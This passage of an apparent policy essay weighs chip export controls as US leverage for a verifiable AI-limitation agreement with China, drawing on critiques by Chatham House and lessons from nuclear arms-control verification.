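A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce. If the limit were 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand hidden H100s would need about 32 years to reach it. Cheating would require a very large data centre, and a country under embargo might struggle to fill one. But a higher ceiling would also permit more capable systems, and a threefold yearly improvement in methods would cancel the extra margin in just over six years.

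Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. This is a good argument about keeping up with the leader, but it matters less if an agreement sets a fixed ceiling on computing power, because an old chip performs as many operations as it did when it was new.

### Can the United States bargain with controls it already uses?

The United States has already used much of its leverage over chips to compete with China. If it denies China the best chips whatever China does, it cannot use the threat of denial to enforce limits on AI, and China gains nothing by accepting such limits. Washington would have to offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections.

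Control over chips could enforce an agreement to restrain AI, since the 2025 bargain over magnets and the later H200 sales show that the export controls are negotiable. But China did not have to limit its AI development or admit an inspector in either case, and every chip sold on such terms leaves less to offer in later negotiations.

Domestic politics makes it harder for the president to offer China chips in return for inspections. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were putting pressure on Trump over his September 2026 meeting with Xi. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would prevent the president from offering those chips unless Congress wrote in an exception for a verified agreement.

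China would also need to believe that the chips would keep coming. Chinese negotiators would remember that the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Delivering chips in instalments, each after a successful inspection, would reduce the risk for both sides.

Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the leverage in this bargain has a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between a quarter and a half of it after a decade. Their passage on this came largely from Claude, an AI model, and its sources include a report on protecting AI models from theft, so the estimate is probably little more than an informed guess. But it is hard to dispute that the leverage will shrink. China will have less reason to make concessions for access to foreign chips as its own improve, so an offer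 made in 2027 should win more concessions than the same offer in 2035.

### Are chips still the right thing to control?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls cannot hold China back for long. Smugglers get around them, developers make their models more efficient, and countries can benefit from using smaller models throughout their economies without having the best one. It cites DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals.

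The first two points are serious problems for enforcing a fixed ceiling, but less so for keeping a lead. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' compute. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. A chip embargo does not stop such copying, but a company that copies a model depends on someone else having made it first.

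The point about smaller models matters more for economic competition than for an agreement on the most capable systems. But if small models became dangerous, they would be a problem for such an agreement too. The treaty's drafters worry about this because ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train dangerous ones.

Chatham House would add other controls, including limits on training compute, restrictions on what users can ask a model to do and checks on who rents computing power. It thinks getting around all of them would be much harder than getting around one. That seems sensible, though most of these controls work only while someone can supervise the data centres. A government outside China can impose them on companies in its own territory and on foreign customers who rent from those companies, but not on a Chinese company that runs its own model on its own chips.

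### Would China keep its word?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty and to Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also think AI is impossible to inspect, because the same model can draft both a legal document and a phishing campaign.

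The last argument applies to rules about how people use AI. Limits on training are easier to check because they concern large numbers of chips working together for days or months. Dodge and Hochberg also want to control chips already in circulation, which would require much of the same tracking as a treaty. Inspectors would still have the harder job of telling forbidden training from permitted work.

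Nuclear agreements suggest that rivals can verify each other's promises without trusting each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure, and together these systems detected all the known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did worse. Iraq, for example, came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared.

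Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record, so it may look better than it was. Baker also warns that governments may be less willing to accept intrusive inspections for AI while they consider it a lower priority than nuclear weapons. Even so, the record is better than Dodge and Hochberg's account of arms control suggests. Their own example of Versailles was mainly a failure of enforcement, since they say the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act.

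Withholding chips could make it easier to respond to Chinese cheating, because stopping a shipment takes much less resolve than sending an army into the Rhineland. It would not help China respond to American cheating. Inspections would have to reassure both sides, and they will take time to prepare. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one, and recommended developing secure ways to inspect chips and starting a limited system before governments need a complete one. A registry of exported AI chips could be a start, especially if American data centres also had to register theirs.
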